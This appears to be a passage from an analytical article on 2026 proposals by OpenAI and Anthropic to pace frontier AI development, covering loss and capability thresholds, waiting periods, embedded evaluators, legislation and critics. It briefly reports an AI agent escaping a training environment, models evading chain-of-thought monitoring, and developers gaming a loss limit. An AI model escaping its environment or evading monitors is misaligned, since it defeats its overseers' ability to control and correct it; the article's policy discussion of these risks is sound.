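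Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is the weakness that Pachocki had conceded about progress after pretraining. Kaplan put numbers on it by comparing OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures:

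| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

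Kaplan's second objection was that a developer could cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that he thought this would cost almost nothing. His third was that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

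He suggested also tracking models' abilities once all their training is finished, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This is closer to OpenAI's position than the headlines suggested, because Pachocki had asked for "perplexity and other measurements" from the start. The two companies could combine their measures by requiring extra safeguards for any model that crosses either of two thresholds. If these were a loss of 0.89 and a capability score of 145, GPT-4.5 would cross the first and o3 the second, while o1 would cross neither. Cheating would also be harder, since a developer would have to disguise both the model's loss and its performance on tests.

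They seem further apart on what a developer should have to achieve before passing a limit. Monitors now rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Pachocki suggested the milestone for passing the first limit might be a successor to this kind of monitoring. Kaplan agreed that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, but he thought making the monitoring models proportionally stronger would still help catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment. If both hold to these views, OpenAI could want to wait for a method that doesn't exist yet, while Anthropic could consider an improved version of the current one good enough.

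### Who would enforce it?

On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for federal legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest summary. Frontier developers would have to assess a new model's risks when they begin to train it or use it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and every frontier developer would have embedded evaluators. After training a much more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Regulators could block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not kept up.

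Smaller companies would be exempt, states could pass stricter laws, and developers that complied with the federal law could still be sued for harm. Amodei argued that voluntary rules aren't enough because a single developer that ignored them could endanger the public. He compared AI with aviation and medicines, where safety rules are compulsory.

OpenAI's proposal has no equivalent to this. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance, what would happen to a company that broke the rules or where the first limit should be. OpenAI isn't against legislation, and Altman had welcomed a federal framework in September. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily while Congress considered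 a law. The two companies disagree mostly about how much a voluntary limit can achieve without a law behind it.

Amodei's plan also has gaps. He specified the length of the waiting period but left the capability thresholds to a qualified agency. The agency would also have to decide whether a developer's safety work was good enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects such decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power to block models, but would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

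One advantage of such a cap is that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a safety argument. A METR employee, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, mentioned a weakness. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from doing more with the same computing power, so a fixed cap would slow research less each year unless regulators kept lowering it.

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that risk reports and audits would constrain a company that didn't want to be constrained. He points out that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy. A regulator that checked only whether the paperwork existed would learn little from it.

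### Who would have to join?

The blogger Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of the other developers in September. A deal between the two might therefore slow the frontier, but probably not for long. Amodei puts American frontier developers within a few months of one another. If two of them paused for six months, a third that had been three months behind and kept working would be three months ahead when the pause ended.

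Google is the obvious candidate for that role. Hassabis supported pacing, yet Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google broke no promise by doing so, because there was no common limit to respect. Some Google DeepMind researchers also doubted Pachocki's measure, objecting that a low perplexity doesn't prove that a model is accurate. (He had not claimed that it did, and a dangerous model doesn't need to be accurate about everything.)

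Meta may be harder to bring in. Its record on the EU code suggests it will refuse rules that other large developers accept, and Zuckerberg has preferred commitments on auditing to limits on speed. A pact without Meta might still be worth having as long as Meta remained well behind. But if its rivals stopped at a published limit, Meta would know exactly how far it had to go to catch up.

President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after the first essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He signed the accord later that month, so he seems willing to support safety controls that don't slow development. His opposition matters more for this proposal than for most voluntary codes, because Amodei's second step requires government help with antitrust law and the third requires the president to negotiate.

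The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety but also wants to deny it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and stop its companies from copying American models. A government has little reason to accept inspections if it must also accept a permanent disadvantage.

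Amodei expected only modest agreements at first. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. By November the United States had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a measure that required no concessions from either side. Amodei welcomed these steps.

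Whether the Americans need China's agreement depends on how much Chinese developers rely on learning from American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and techniques. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from and would slow down somewhat too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

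Lifland doubts this would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to align superintelligence, and no negotiation between companies can settle that question.

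### What the companies did without a deal

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators in the autumn. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it plans to take them from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would also monitor figures such as how much of the company's research is done by AI. The evaluators get offices, badges and company laptops, much as bank supervisors do in some countries.

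An early result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

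This arrangement is defensible because full disclosure could make the race more dangerous, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But METR says the hidden evidence often had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Mowshowitz also thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because protecting trade secrets turned out to be expensive and annoying.

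OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. The company said the pause came at "a real competitive cost" and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could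 better detect misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable.

Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain. Their estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies comply for the entire time that AI is taking over AI research.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
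|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
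| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians, and those for the 60–90-day wait come from very wide distributions. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. Gould and Bostock (2026) also used a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so their results do not independently confirm his. They explain that a wait delays ASI so little because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

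Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", which makes more sense for Anthropic than for the world as a whole. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. The world would gain only an estimated two or three days, because Anthropic's smaller experiments and everyone else's work would continue. The estimate also leaves out the value of making the model better aligned and harder to steal, which is what Anthropic wanted the time for. That may be worth doing even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

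### What the critics say

Several critics think the steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. Even if six more generations of models come between the start of rapid self-improvement and superintelligence, waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks. The steps also fall short of the year or two Amodei hoped to gain, since even the 60-day wait would gain about four months. Amodei can reply that 14 days is a trial and that he asked Congress for longer. Lifland, who wants a full pause, accepts that practising with a short wait is useful.

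Other critics object that the companies are setting the pace themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company also draws the line between safety research, which the 14-day rule allows, and capability research, which it doesn't. The delay is probably real, since Anthropic had told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement would have been legally risky. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates fairly easily, but someone other than Anthropic would also have to be able to say that the safety work wasn't finished.

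Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose by about 7% eleven days later, when the second essay appeared. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain some of the rise. The timing gives readers reason to suspect the company's motives, though a commercial motive wouldn't make the danger less real.

A third group worries about entrenchment. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also complained that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop AI systems.

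An antitrust exemption would strengthen this objection, because it would let the leading developers privately discuss when to release their most important products. It is less clear whether the limit itself would help or hurt them. If they had to stop at a certain capability, companies behind them could catch up, but a newcomer with a better method couldn't overtake them, and they would keep their customers in the meantime. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies would protect a start-up only until it could compete, when it would need lawyers to comply with the limit. Public thresholds, set by an agency and open to challenge in court, would address more of this problem than private ones could.

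### Deadlock or early bargaining?

It is too early to call the 2026 talks deadlocked. No convenor has proposed a draft limit to the companies, and nobody has settled which companies a deal would need, so there is no way to show that every possible text would fail.

The argument between Anthropic and OpenAI about measurement looks like early bargaining. Both companies published figures they would normally keep secret, and OpenAI acknowledged that its figures showed competitors more clearly where it stood. Kaplan answered Pachocki's proposal within weeks, accepted part of it and suggested additions. Companies that only wanted to look cooperative could have stopped at the friendly posts of September. The White House accord might also give them a forum to continue bargaining, as Altman suggested when he linked the perplexity proposal to the signatories' promise to develop common standards.

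The wider slowdown that Amodei proposed has not reached that stage. Google and Meta have not offered terms, the president is opposed, and China's first public response was hostile. Even Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet named a capability limit that would stop one of their own next models, and they may disagree much more once they do. A threshold that stops one company's model in March and the other's in September would give the second company six months to sell a better product, so the argument over loss and reinforcement learning would be about money as well as science.

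Anthropic is due to begin its postponed training run in January. Amodei has said the company will wait longer if he isn't satisfied with the progress on security and alignment, but OpenAI has not promised to wait with it.
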